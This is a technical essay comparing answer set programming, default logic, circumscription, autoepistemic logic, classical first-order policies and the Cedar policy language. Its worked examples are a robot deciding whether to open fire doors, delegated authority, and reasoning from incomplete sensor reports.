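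Gupta and colleagues recover part of that record by naming their constraints. In their longest example, John borrows Smith's car and has to return it by noon, but he falls ill at eight and returns it at two in the afternoon. The program derives `fail_to_return_by_noon` from the illness, which lifts the noon deadline, and their software prints the chain of reasons. But if John is late without an excuse that the program recognises, the program has no answer set. The named constraint thus records excused failures but not unexcused ones, which matter more for safety.

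A writer can use both methods by separating what the robot may still choose from what has already happened:

```
{open(D)} :- door(D).
:- open(D), not -forbidden(D).
violation(D) :- opened(D), forbidden(D).
```

Here `open` is a proposed action, and `opened` comes from the log. The constraint is stricter than the earlier one because it requires an established permission. If maintenance has switched off the prohibition but nobody has given permission, the robot keeps the door shut. The last rule must include times when it is used with a real log. Otherwise, once an evacuation ends and `evacuation` is no longer a fact, the program will record a violation for a door the robot opened legitimately during the evacuation.

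### The link to default logic

Gelfond and Lifschitz showed in 1991 that answer set programs without disjunction are a special case of Reiter's default theories. Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, describes the translation for rules without strong negation. The positive conditions become the prerequisite, each `not b` becomes a justification ¬b, and the head becomes the conclusion:

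a₁ ∧ ... ∧ aₘ : ¬b₁, ..., ¬bₙ / c

With strong negation, the only change is that the a's, b's and c may be negated statements. The three fire-door rules become

- door : ¬evacuation / forbidden
- door ∧ evacuation : ¬smoke / ¬forbidden
- door ∧ smoke : true / forbidden

Each answer set then corresponds to one extension, which consists of the answer set's classical consequences. The guarded rule `forbidden(D) :- door(D), not -forbidden(D).` corresponds to the normal default `door(D) : forbidden(D) / forbidden(D)`, because it is consistent to assume that `-forbidden(D)` is false exactly when it is consistent to assume `forbidden(D)`.

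Answer set programming also shares a weakness of default logic. Saving a derived conclusion, such as the door's maintenance flag, as a fact can create a second answer set with the opposite verdict.

What the language gives up is the full range of classical formulas. In default logic, facts, prerequisites and conclusions can be any sentences, whereas here they are single literals or lists of them. One loss is reasoning backwards. Take the rule

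```
-open(D) :- locked(D).
```

If a camera shows that the door is open, it follows in classical logic that the door is not locked. The answer set program can't derive this until the writer adds `-locked(D) :- open(D).` This one-way reading was desirable in the fire door example, but in a description of how doors work, each missing contrapositive may leave out a valid conclusion.

Reports of the form "smoke or gas" are another loss, since a program without disjunction cannot state them directly. Disjunctive heads bring them back, but the link to default logic then no longer holds. Suppose that either smoke or gas is behind a door, and each is a reason to keep it shut:

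```
smoke(d1) ; gas(d1).
forbidden(d1) :- smoke(d1).
forbidden(d1) :- gas(d1).
```

Both answer sets contain `forbidden(d1)`. In default logic, with the two rules written as defaults, the only extension contains "smoke or gas" but neither one separately, so neither prerequisite is met and the prohibition does not follow. The answer set program gives the safer result here because each answer set contains either smoke or gas, so one of the rules applies. Putting the two rules into W as classical implications makes the prohibition follow in default logic too.

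Answer set programs, as usually defined, treat different names as different objects. If the fire brigade's system calls a door `d1` and the building's system calls the same door `east_exit`, a report of `smoke(d1)` does not stop the robot from opening `east_exit`. In default logic with full first-order logic, you can state that both names refer to the same door. In an answer set program, someone has to merge the names or write rules that copy each property from one to the other.

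An answer set program with finitely many names and no function symbols has finitely many ground rules, so a solver can always determine whether a conclusion follows. No algorithm can always do this for default logic with full first-order logic.

### A formula close to circumscription

Ferraris and colleagues define stable models without grounding or a reduct, using a formula that differs from circumscription in one detail. Let F be the conjunction of the rules and facts, written as classical formulas, and let p stand for the list of predicates whose meaning the rules determine. Circumscription with all these predicates minimised is

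F ∧ ¬∃u [u < p ∧ F(u)]

and the stable models are the models of

F ∧ ¬∃u [u < p ∧ F\*(u)]

In both, a smaller choice u of the predicates excludes a model if it passes the test in the brackets. F\*(u) differs from F(u) only in its treatment of implication:

(G → H)\* = (G\* → H\*) ∧ (G → H)

Since ¬G is short for "G implies a contradiction", a negated condition keeps the truth value it had in the original model. In the reduct, the guess likewise determines whether each `not` condition holds.

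Suppose the robot is at a door and the only rule is ¬ab1 → forbidden. If we minimise both predicates, circumscription has two minimal models, one where only *forbidden* is true and one where only *ab1* is true. The second is minimal because making both predicates false would break the rule, since the door wouldn't be abnormal, yet nothing would be forbidden. Under F\*, however, ¬ab1 keeps its value from the original model. In the second model that value is false, so the rule still holds when both predicates are false, and the model with the unsupported abnormality is not stable. In the first model ¬ab1 is true, so removing *forbidden* breaks the rule. The only stable model is therefore the one where *forbidden* is true.

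In circumscription, the writer obtained this result by choosing a policy: minimise *ab1* and let *forbidden* vary. In an answer set program, the direction of the rule takes over that job. This makes the way a rule is written more important. The two rules

```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), not evacuation.
evacuation   :- door(D), not forbidden(D).
```

are the same sentence in classical logic. But if `door(d1)` is the only fact, the first rule alone forbids opening the door, while the second alone makes the robot conclude that there is an evacuation. A reviewer who tidies up a rule book by the laws of classical logic can therefore reverse its verdicts. Ferraris and colleagues describe a safe test. Two formulas are "strongly equivalent" if one can replace the other in any program without changing the stable models, and this is the case exactly when a somewhat weaker logic, called here-and-there,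 proves them equivalent.

The writer can still hold a predicate fixed. Ferraris and colleagues prove that leaving a predicate out of the list p has the same effect as keeping it there and adding a choice rule for it. If `{evacuation}.` is added to the three original fire-door rules, the fact `door(d1)` gives two answer sets. One contains an evacuation and a permission, and the other contains a prohibition but no evacuation or permission. The robot therefore gets no skeptical verdict, as with circumscription when *evacuation* was fixed.

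The two formulas give the same models whenever the rules are simple implications without negation. In *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus*, Lee and Palla (2012) show that this also holds for a larger class, which they call canonical formulas. They use the result to translate these two languages for reasoning about actions and events into answer set programs, so that a solver can compute what follows.

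## Listing every exception in classical logic instead

An answer set program can forbid opening the door given only the fact *door*, because it treats an unreported evacuation as no evacuation. In classical logic, the rule writer lists every exception, and someone must supply the facts that rule each one out. Such a list is hard to complete, as Brewka and colleagues point out, but nonmonotonic rules also cover only the exceptions that somebody wrote down. The two approaches can still be compared on how they handle missing facts, how much work the list takes to maintain, and how long it becomes.

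### The fire door as a definition

In classical logic, one sentence can state all three rules:

forbidden ↔ door ∧ (¬evacuation ∨ smoke)

This "if and only if" sentence is a full definition. Opening a fire door is forbidden if there is no evacuation or if there is smoke, and it is allowed otherwise.

| What the robot knows | Verdict that follows | Fact missing for the wanted verdict |
|---|---|---|
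| door | none | ¬evacuation |
| door, evacuation | none | ¬smoke |
| door, evacuation, smoke | forbidden | none |

The definition fails the basic test in two of three cases, but it gives the right answer in both once someone adds the missing fact.

The number of missing facts grows with the list. Suppose a prohibition has n exceptions:

forbidden ↔ door ∧ ¬e₁ ∧ ... ∧ ¬eₙ

If the robot rules out all the exceptions but one, that one might still hold, and opening the door would then be allowed. *Forbidden* therefore follows only from all n negative facts, provided the exceptions are independent, meaning that no fact about one settles another. An alarm panel that sends "no alarm" every second supplies ¬evacuation automatically, but no device is likely to supply "nobody is injured behind this door".

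The robot can still behave safely before it has all the facts if its controller opens a door only when it can prove ¬forbidden. If it knows only *door*, it can't prove this, so the door stays shut. During an evacuation it also needs proof that there is no smoke, so a broken detector keeps the door shut. Monotonicity helps here because removing a premise never makes anything new provable, so a lost message can only make the robot refuse more often. In the answer set program, by contrast, losing the report `smoke(d1)` during an evacuation turns a prohibition into a permission.

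This protection has limits. If one detector reports smoke and another reports clear air, the facts contradict each other and every sentence follows from them, including ¬forbidden. The controller must therefore check that its facts are consistent before acting on a proof. Also, any rule that depends on *forbidden* has no effect until *forbidden* is proved, such as a rule that directs people to another exit when the robot must not open this one.

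Refusing for lack of a proof is itself a default, because the system withdraws the refusal when the missing facts arrive. The design keeps the rules in classical logic and applies this single default outside them.

### Adding one exception to thirty rules

Suppose the robot has 30 prohibitions, covering things such as fire doors, lifts and gas valves, and an evacuation or a fire officer's order overrides any of them. If the writer spells out the exceptions, each rule contains ¬evacuation ∧ ¬order. Adding maintenance as an exception then takes 30 edits, and if the writer misses a rule, that prohibition stays in force during maintenance.

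A defined predicate reduces this to one edit. All 30 rules use the condition ¬exempt, and a separate sentence defines it:

exempt ↔ evacuation ∨ order

To add maintenance as an exception, the writer changes the right-hand side to *evacuation ∨ order ∨ maintenance*. Classical lists are therefore hard to maintain only when they are written out in full.

However, the writer still has to change an old sentence, whereas elaboration tolerance, as McCarthy describes it, means making changes only by adding new ones. If a second author leaves the old definition alone and adds exempt ↔ maintenance, the two definitions together imply that maintenance takes place exactly when there is an evacuation or an order, which is false. One person or program therefore has to be in charge of the definition. A shared predicate can also be too broad. If maintenance should unlock doors but not gas valves, the writer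 needs two predicates, just as with `ab` predicates.

Programs sometimes have to replace such defined terms with their full definitions. In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman describe a video shop where every adult member may send questions to a helpdesk. Two rules define "adult", one for each of two states, and three define "member", one for each type of membership. Replacing both terms with their definitions turns one policy into six, because the number of resulting policies is the product of the number of rules for each term. From examples in US social security and medical privacy rules, Halpern and Weissman judged that a policy typically uses fewer than three defined terms, each with fewer than five defining rules. One policy of that size becomes at most 16, and a program can generate these while people read the short version.

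### Completing a program

A program can also assemble the definition from separate lines, so that each author only adds rules. The standard method is the completion that Keith Clark introduced in 1978. It collects all the rules with the same head, joins their bodies with "or", reads `not` as ¬, and replaces "if" with "if and only if". Take the two rules that forbid opening the door:

```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), not evacuation.
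forbidden(D) :- door(D), smoke(D).
```

Their completion is

forbidden(D) ↔ (door(D) ∧ ¬evacuation) ∨ (door(D) ∧ smoke(D))

which is equivalent to the definition of *forbidden* given above. If an author adds a rule for drills on a new line, the program recomputes the definition with drills included.

Completion also makes a statement false if it has no rule and is not a fact. If nobody has reported an evacuation, the completed theory includes ¬evacuation, so completion supplies the n negative facts that the prohibition needs. A writer who prefers the cautious controller can complete only *forbidden* and let the sensors determine *evacuation* and *smoke*.

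François Fages proved in 1994 that the models of a finite program's completion are exactly its answer sets if the program is tight. To define tightness, we draw an arrow from the head of each rule to each of its conditions that has no `not`. The program is tight if no path of arrows leads from a statement back to itself. If a statement is true in a model of the completion, at least one of its rules must have a true body. The conditions in that body without `not` must in turn have rules with true bodies, and so on. Since the arrows never form a circle, the chain ends in facts or in rules whose conditions all contain `not`. Following the chain in the opposite direction derives the same statements, as an answer set requires.

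The fire-door program with `ab1` and `ab2` is tight, so its completion gives the same verdicts if we treat `-forbidden` as a separate statement that cannot be true together with `forbidden`. Circles through `not` do not affect this agreement, because they cause the same failures in both versions. For example, the rule `p :- not p.` has no answer set, and its completion, p ↔ ¬p, is a contradiction. For tight programs, the writer can choose whichever notation is easier to read and maintain. But the completion describes one fixed set of facts, so someone must recompute it when a new alarm sounds.

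### Authority that goes in a circle

The two versions can differ when a program isn't tight. Suppose the robot obeys authorised officers, who may pass their authority on:

```
authorised(X) :- appointed(X).
authorised(X) :- delegates(Y,X), authorised(Y).
delegates(a,b).
delegates(b,a).
```

Officers a and b have each delegated to the other, but nobody has appointed either of them. The completion reduces to

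authorised(a) ↔ authorised(b)

This has two models, one in which both officers have authority and one in which neither does. The program's only answer set is the one in which neither has authority, because authority can't be derived from the facts for either officer. The extra model resembles the permission that supports itself in Moore's autoepistemic logic.

The harm depends on how the robot uses the models. A controller that requires proof of authority still refuses the orders, because *authorised(a)* is false in one of the models. A planner that accepts any model fitting the rules may use the one in which both officers have authority, and then follow their orders. The same problem arises with escape routes if a room leads outside when it has an exit or connects to a room that leads outside. The completion allows two connected rooms without an exit to count as leading outside, each because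 of the other.

Fangzhen Lin and Yuting Zhao found the classical sentences that remove these extra models. A loop is a set of statements in which each depends on every other through conditions without `not`. Some rules support a member of the loop from outside, meaning that the head is in the loop but none of the conditions without `not` is. If r₁ to rₙ are these rules and l₁ to lₘ are the members of the loop, the loop formula, as *Reducing Fuzzy Answer Set Programming to Model Finding in Fuzzy Logics* (2011) restates it, is

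(l₁ ∨ ... ∨ lₘ) → (body of r₁ ∨ ... ∨ body of rₙ)

If anything in the loop is true, then the body of some outside rule must be true. For the two officers this becomes

authorised(a) ∨ authorised(b) → appointed(a) ∨ appointed(b)

Nobody has appointed either officer, so neither has authority. When no outside rule exists, the loop formula makes everything in the loop false. Lin and Zhao proved that the answer sets of a program are exactly the models of its completion that satisfy all its loop formulas. Gebser et al. recount that this result made it possible to find answer sets with solvers for classical propositional logic, and led to the systems ASSAT and Cmodels.

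Loop formulas can also contain variables, so they don't have to be written separately for each door or officer. *On Loop Formulas with Variables* (2023) gives an example in which a predicate p holds of an object if q does, and q holds if p does. Four patterns cover all the loops of that program, however many objects there are. Delegation has no finite list of patterns, because officers can form circles of any size and each size needs its own pattern.

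### How long the classical version gets

The number of loops can grow very quickly. If each of ten officers may delegate to any other, every group of two or more is a loop, for a total of 1,013. With 20 officers there are more than a million. Some programs don't need every loop formula, so they may have a shorter classical translation.

In 2006, Vladimir Lifschitz and Alexander Razborov proved that short translations do not always exist, provided that a widely believed assumption holds. Their example resembles a rule that gives an officer authority when two officers who already have it both sign. An answer set program can state this rule in a length that grows only polynomially with the number of officers, but under the assumption, no equivalent classical formula using the same statements can. The assumption, written P ⊄ NC¹/poly, is that some problem in P is not in NC¹/poly. P contains the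 problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC¹/poly contains those for which polynomially long propositional formulas exist, one for each input size.

Lifschitz and Razborov's assumption still appears to be neither proved nor refuted. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), a paper on the limits of small circuits, cites two recent results, but neither settles it. The first is OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. This does not affect the assumption, because a faster algorithm for a hard problem does not provide short formulas for easy ones. The second is Mishra and Santhanam's proof that certain functions of n inputs need circuits with about 3.5n gates. A bound that grows in proportion to n is far too small to prove the assumption.

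Whatever the answer, a writer can avoid the blow-up by adding new statements to the translation. One way is to give each officer a level number and keep the original rules as ordinary implications. A further sentence for each officer then requires authority to come from a lower level:

authorised(a) → appointed(a) ∨ (delegates(b,a) ∧ authorised(b) ∧ level(b) < level(a))

If a and b had authority only from each other, each would need a lower level than the other, which is impossible. With n officers there are at most n(n−1) possible delegations, and each level needs only about log₂ n binary digits, so the translation stays fairly short. Its main drawback is readability, since the reviewer now sees numbers that appear nowhere in the building's rules.

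Classical formulas are sometimes shorter than equivalent answer set programs. For example, a door might be unlocked when an odd number of its switches are up. A polynomially long classical formula can state this rule, but every equivalent answer set program without disjunction or new statements is exponentially long. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

The fire door's rules are tight, so none of this applies to them. A writer needs to consider loops only when rules describe things that can depend on each other in a circle, such as delegation or connected rooms.

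### Policies as first-order implications

Halpern and Weissman argue for using classical logic in access control, the rules for who may do what. They write each policy as a first-order sentence in which a list of conditions implies "permitted" or "not permitted". An action is allowed if the permission follows from the policies and the facts, and forbidden if the prohibition follows. No algorithm can decide in general whether either one follows, but they define a restricted language, Lithium, in which a program can do so in polynomial time. They found that Lithium could express the policies they collected from libraries of all sizes, up to the Library of Congress, and from US law on medical privacy and social security.

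The fire-door rules become three one-way sentences:

door ∧ ¬evacuation → forbidden
door ∧ smoke → forbidden
door ∧ evacuation ∧ ¬smoke → ¬forbidden

Halpern and Weissman prove that a program can answer questions about permission from the permitting rules alone if no permission and prohibition together imply a new fact about the world. These rules meet that condition. The permission and the general prohibition together imply only that there is an evacuation or there isn't, and the permission and the smoke rule together imply only that there is smoke or there isn't. The robot can therefore decide whether it may open the door by looking only at the last sentence. Another of their theorems guarantees that these rules never contradict each other, as long as the facts are consistent.

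The same check finds a missing exception. If the writer leaves ¬smoke out of the permission, the permission and the smoke rule together imply that there is never smoke behind a fire door during an evacuation. Halpern and Weissman give a similar example in which faculty members may chair committees and students may not, which implies that no student is a faculty member. If Alice is a student and anyone who isn't faculty may take naps, it follows that Alice may nap. Halpern and Weissman recommend showing such implied facts to the policy's author, who can judge whether the fact is true or one of the policies is wrong. In the fire door example, the writer would see that the implied fact is false and add the missing exception.

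They prefer one-way sentences to full definitions because many actions are neither permitted nor forbidden. Suppose a hospital checks its rules against federal regulations, which don't cover where nurses park. If everything not expressly permitted counts as forbidden, the hospital appears to break federal law by letting nurses use a car park. An "if and only if" definition of *forbidden* has the opposite bias, because it allows everything it does not forbid. If a fire officer and a ventilation engineer each write such a definition, the two together imply that no case on which they differ occurs in the building, as with the two definitions of *exempt*. One-way sentences let each author leave the other's matters unaddressed.

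They object to the closed-world assumption because people can choose what to reveal. Suppose a lender's policy says that Alice may apply for a loan if she does not have bad credit. Her credit is bad, so she withholds her credit report, and a program that treats unproved statements as false lets her apply. In classical logic she would have to prove that her credit is not bad. Because classical logic is monotonic, no one can gain a permission by withholding a fact. This may matter more than convenience for a robot or software agent that gathers its own evidence, since a rule with `not smoke(D)` can permit it to do more if it looks for smoke less.

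### "Unless" in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products, brings much of this approach into everyday use. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe it, each policy either permits or forbids a kind of request, and may add conditions introduced by `when` and `unless`. Cedar refuses every request that no policy permits, and one matching `forbid` overrides any number of `permit` policies. The fire-door rules could be

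```
permit (principal, action == Action::"open", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"open", resource)
when   { resource.fireDoor }
unless { context.evacuation };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"open", resource)
when   { resource.fireDoor && context.smoke };
```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, `resource` is the door, and `context` holds the circumstances. The building's software sends true or false for *evacuation* and *smoke* with each request, so it supplies the negative facts that the classical definition needs. With those values, Cedar produces all three intended verdicts.

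AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the `unless` clause switches off the prohibition but does not grant permission. The robot can open the door in an evacuation only because the first policy permits opening doors in general. An `unless` clause is therefore the weaker kind of exception, like maintenance in the answer set program.

A missing value is dangerous in this encoding. According to the security guide for Cedar, a policy that causes an error is ignored. If the request leaves out `evacuation`, the general prohibition causes an error and drops out, and the robot may open the fire door on an ordinary day. If it leaves out `smoke`, the smoke rule drops out during an evacuation. One Cloud Please works through a similar case, in which a prohibition disappears because the request does not say whether the user is on an administrators' network. The remedy is to test that each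 value is present:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"open", resource)
when   { resource.fireDoor }
unless { context has evacuation && context.evacuation &&
         context has smoke && !context.smoke };
```

This one policy replaces both prohibitions. Like the cautious controller, it keeps the door shut unless the request reports both an evacuation and the absence of smoke. Given a description of the expected data, Cedar's validator flags any optional value that a policy uses without first checking that it is present, which helps writers find the error beforehand. One Cloud Please also suggests that software could refuse a request whenever Cedar reports an error during evaluation.

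A new prohibition, such as a rule for drills, takes one more `forbid` policy and leaves the old ones as they are. A new exception is harder to add. A `permit` for a fire officer's order can't override the existing prohibition, so the writer has to edit the prohibition's `unless` clause. Cedar policies also can't refer to one another, so 30 policies can't share a definition of *exempt*. If the 30 actions have the same exceptions, the writer can put them into a group and cover them with one policy. Otherwise the building's software can compute `exempt` and send it with each request, but then a reviewer who reads only the policies won't see what it means.

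These restrictions let programs check Cedar policies against every possible request. The programs translate the policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true. Cutler and colleagues report that translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average in their examples. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how this kind of analysis catches a misplaced exception. A photo-sharing service lets owners see all their own photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits the policy into three, one of which forbids access to private files. The analysis shows that the new set permits less than the old one, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the condition into an `unless` clause on the public permission makes the new set equivalent to the original, which the analysis confirms.

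*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove five such analyses correct, and AWS runs a version of them in production. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight published example applications, including policies that had no effect because others already covered the same requests. These analyses compare policies with each other or with a stated property, so they cannot reveal a case that nobody thought of, such as gas.

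Cedar also avoids circular authority by restricting what its data may contain. Policies have no general loops, and the groups that people and things belong to must not form a circle. The solver does not enforce this rule on groups by itself. In one of Torlak's examples, it returns a model in which a category of courses is its own ancestor, much as the completion returned two officers who authorised each other. SymCert adds constraints that exclude such circles for everything the policies can refer to, then repairs the rest of the model. If a building's delegations were recorded as group memberships, b's delegation to a would have to be rejected once a had delegated to b.

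## How each language decides when information is missing or partial

If a request to Cedar leaves out a value, any policy that needs the value causes an error. The four nonmonotonic languages still draw conclusions and raise no error, so the writer has to work out beforehand what the rules will conclude when a sensor fails. Four cases show how the languages differ: a sensor that reports nothing, a report that one of two arms is broken, a door that leads to one of two wards, and a strict rule that also works backwards. Unless stated otherwise, the robot accepts only skeptical conclusions.

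### A silent sensor

A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. An answer set program can express this in two ways:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

The first rule lets the bus cross if nobody has reported a train, the second only if something establishes that none is coming. Gomez Alvarez, in *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the answer sets of several small programs built from these rules:

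| Program | Answer set |
|---|---|
| `cross :- not train.` | `cross` |
| `cross :- -train.` | empty |
| `cross :- -train.` with the fact `-train.` | `cross`, `-train` |
| `cross :- -train.` with the rule `-train :- not train.` | `cross`, `-train` |

In the last program, the crossing rule still requires proof that the line is clear, but the added rule, which is the closed-world assumption for trains, supplies that proof whenever nobody has reported a train. Gelfond argued that this assumption should be stated in the program rather than built into the definition of the language. A reviewer can then find it, though it may be in a file that somebody else wrote to connect the sensors. Such files are probably common. Lifschitz observes in *Two-Valued Logic Programs* that most applications of answer set programming do not use the difference between "false" and "unknown", and that many contain no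 strong negation.

Real bus drivers have to follow the stricter rule. Operation Lifesaver (2025), a rail safety organisation, tells them that they must look and listen before crossing even if the warning signals do not indicate a train, so a silent signal does not count as `-train`.

The fire-door program contains `not` in two places, and a silent sensor has opposite effects there:

```
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), not evacuation.
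-forbidden(D) :- door(D), evacuation, not smoke(D).
```

If the evacuation alarm fails, `not evacuation` holds and the robot leaves the door shut. If the smoke detector fails during an evacuation, `not smoke(D)` holds and the robot may open the door onto a fire. As a working rule, default negation is dangerous when the missing information concerns a hazard, but safe when it concerns an exception to a prohibition, if "safe" means only that the door stays shut.

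The rule is harder to apply when abnormality predicates come between the sensor and the verdict. In the version with `ab1` and `ab2`, smoke yields `ab2`, which stops `ab1` from blocking the prohibition. The writer can count the `not`s on each path from a report to `forbidden`. Smoke has one path with two and another, through the strict smoke rule, with none, while evacuation's path has one. In a program without cycles through `not`, losing a report can only add a prohibition if all its paths have odd counts, and can only remove one if they all have even counts, so the sensors behind the even-count reports are the ones that need checking.

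A long-standing principle in computer security, called fail-safe defaults, supports the same choice. A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it, because people soon notice a mistaken refusal, but a mistaken grant can go unnoticed in normal use. The general prohibition follows this principle, but the permission with `not smoke(D)` violates it by granting access when the system finds no reason to refuse. Antoniou describes a similar use of defaults, "no-risk reasoning", in which we draw a conclusion that may not be the most probable because a different decision could be disastrous.

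To repair the permission, the writer can demand a report of clear air:

```
-forbidden(D) :- door(D), evacuation, -smoke(D).
```

This change alone leaves a gap. If the detector is silent, the evacuation still switches off the general prohibition, but the permission no longer applies, so the answer set contains no verdict. The software that controls the robot must then treat "no verdict" as a refusal, or the writer must add

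```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), not -smoke(D).
```

Adding a constraint such as `:- door(D), not smoke(D), not -smoke(D).` is more drastic. Lifschitz uses this kind of constraint to exclude incomplete answer sets. If a detector reports nothing, the program has no answer set. Somebody will notice the fault, but the robot also loses its verdicts about every other door.

The same repair works in the other nonmonotonic languages. In default logic, the writer moves ¬smoke from the justification to the prerequisite, or adds it to the prerequisite if the permission did not mention smoke. In autoepistemic logic, the writer adds the condition L ¬smoke to the permission. In circumscription with the cancellation axiom, the writer makes ¬smoke an ordinary condition of the permission. Smoke then no longer makes any rule abnormal, so the robot stops assuming that there is none. Each of these encodings gives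 no verdict until a report arrives, as the classical definition already did.

In the ranked version of circumscription, the repaired permission leads the robot to conclude that there *is* smoke, because smoke would let the general prohibition hold without an abnormality. Holding *smoke* fixed prevents this.

### One of two arms is broken

Sometimes a report arrives but is incomplete. Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, imagines that we once saw a man called Matt with a broken arm and cannot remember which arm it was. Antoniou gives the example to a robot:

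- W: brokenA ∨ brokenB
- true : usableA ∧ ¬brokenA / usableA
- true : usableB ∧ ¬brokenB / usableB

If we guess that both defaults apply, the resulting set contains *usableA*, *usableB* and the report. It does not contain *brokenA*, so it is consistent to assume that arm A is intact and arm B is the broken one. It is also consistent to assume that arm B is intact. Both defaults therefore pass the consistency check, and the set is an extension. It is the only one, because a default left out of the guess would still apply. The robot concludes that both arms are usable although it knows that one of them is broken. It will then try to lift an injured person even under a rule that allows this only when both arms work.

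Poole calls this result a bug. To use arm A, the robot assumes that the arm is intact, but it doesn't record the assumption, and so never draws the consequence that arm B is broken. Autoepistemic logic has the same problem with the rule

¬L ¬usableA ∧ ¬L brokenA → usableA

and its counterpart for arm B. The report implies neither *brokenA* nor *brokenB*, so the robot believes neither, and both rules apply.

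In circumscription, the rules are ¬abA → usableA and brokenA → abA, with the same pair for arm B. We minimise the abnormalities and let the other predicates vary. The report implies at least one abnormality, so there are two kinds of minimal model, one with only arm A broken and one with only arm B broken. We can conclude that at least one arm is usable, but not that both are, so the robot does not lift anyone.

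A disjunctive answer set program also avoids the mistake:

```
arm(a). arm(b).
broken(a) ; broken(b).
usable(X) :- arm(X), not broken(X).
lift :- usable(a), usable(b).
```

Each of its two answer sets contains one usable arm, and neither contains `lift`. The semicolon is essential because if the writer records the report as the constraint `:- not broken(a), not broken(b).`, there is no answer set, since a constraint cannot support `broken`. In classical logic, with "usable" defined as "not broken", the report implies that the arms are not both usable.

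A writer who prefers default logic can repair this in several ways. Constrained default logic gives an extension for each arm. In disjunctive default logic, as Antoniou explains, the report brokenA | brokenB requires each extension to contain one of the alternatives. The simplest repair is to keep Reiter's logic and add the strict rules brokenA → ¬usableA and brokenB → ¬usableB. If the robot then concludes usableA, it follows that arm A is intact, so arm B is broken and therefore not usable, which blocks the other default.

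The broken-arms example can also show which definition a program follows. *Borhan* (2023), which presents a system for default logic with priorities, includes it among its test cases and gives two extensions as the expected result, each with one usable arm. Reiter's definition gives a single extension for the same defaults.

With more alternatives, caution becomes expensive. Suppose an alarm reports smoke behind one of forty fire doors without identifying the door, and the space behind a fire door is normally clear. Poole proves that no default reasoner can have all four of these properties:

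- It applies a default to a thing if it knows nothing else about that thing.
- If it concludes two sentences separately, it also concludes both together.
- It can represent "or", and it accepts any defaults that do not directly conflict.
- It never concludes anything that it knows to be false.

In the forty-door example, the reasoner uses the first property to conclude of each door that it is clear, and the second to conclude that all forty are clear, which contradicts the alarm. Circumscription and skeptical reasoning give up the first property, so no door counts as clear until somebody checks. Poole points out that the presumption of innocence fails in the same way, because circumscription no longer presumes any particular person innocent once we know that somebody is guilty. Reasoners that accept whatever holds in a single extension give up the second property instead. Such a robot could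 open all forty doors in turn, including one with smoke behind it, because each door is clear in some extension.

### A door to one of two wards

A hospital robot knows that a door leads to ward A or ward B, but not which. Opening a door to either ward is normally forbidden. In default logic, the obvious encoding is

- wardA : forbidden / forbidden
- wardB : forbidden / forbidden

The facts contain only wardA ∨ wardB, so neither default applies, as with "smoke or gas". The only extension contains no verdict, so a robot that is allowed to do anything not forbidden opens the door.

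Brewka and colleagues list the missing principle under the name "Or": if a conclusion follows from A and also from B, it should follow from "A or B". Normal defaults satisfy it if they have no prerequisites. The writer can therefore move the condition into the conclusion:

- true : (wardA → forbidden) / (wardA → forbidden)
- true : (wardB → forbidden) / (wardB → forbidden)

Both defaults apply, so *forbidden* follows whichever ward the door leads to. However, these defaults also let the robot infer a door's location from permission to open it. If a nurse permits the robot to open a door whose location it does not know at all, the robot infers that the door leads to neither ward.

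Circumscription gives *forbidden* without any special form. From wardA ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden and wardB ∧ ¬ab2 → forbidden, the minimal models contain no abnormality, so one of the rules applies in each. In answer set programming, the disjunctive fact `wardA ; wardB.` gives two answer sets, both with `forbidden`. In autoepistemic logic, the result depends on where the writer puts the L. The rule wardA ∧ ¬L ¬forbidden → forbidden, with its counterpart for ward B, yields the prohibition. If the condition is L wardA instead, the prohibition does not follow, because the robot believes neither *wardA* nor *wardB*. Konolige's translation of default logic puts an L before every prerequisite, so it has the same gap as default logic.

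Classical logic can always reason by cases, once somebody has ruled out the exceptions.

*A Semantic Tableau Method for Argument Construction* (2022) notes that logicians do not agree on how reasoning by cases should work with defaults. It proposes that the conclusions in each case should be those we would draw if further information had removed the uncertainty. The ward door is forbidden under this proposal, since learning which ward is behind it would lead to a prohibition either way. This seems right for a policy, because opening the door breaks a rule whichever ward it is. The proposal is less clearly right for defaults about frequencies, because two signs can each make smoke more probable even though "at least one of the signs is present" makes it less probable.

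The languages also differ in how they handle evidence that favours one case. *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (2017) discusses another of Poole's examples, in which a man has broken his left or right arm and writes legibly. Legible writing normally indicates that the right arm is not broken. In Reiter's logic this default applies, so it follows that the left arm is broken. This does not follow in disjunctive default logic, because the right arm is broken in one of the extensions, which blocks the default. The corresponding answer set program also does not determine which arm is broken.

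The robot might know that there is smoke behind door 1 or door 2 and measure a normal temperature at door 1. In Reiter's logic, a default that treats a normal temperature as a sign of clear air would lead to the conclusion that the smoke is behind door 2. The answer set program would keep both possibilities open, which is better unless the writer is willing to rely on temperature to rule out smoke.

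### Rules that run backwards

In default logic and circumscription, the strict rule door ∧ smoke → forbidden also works backwards, so permission to open the door during an evacuation implies that there is no smoke. In circumscription, such inferences can also disable unrelated rules. Poole shows this with kinds of birds, but it can also happen with doors. Suppose every fire door is a ward, kitchen or garage door. Ward doors are exempt from the general prohibition, and kitchen doors are an exception to the rule that fire doors close by themselves. If the kinds may vary and the robot knows only that it is at a fire door, the door is a garage door in the model with the least abnormality, so the robot concludes that it is at a garage door and that opening it is forbidden.

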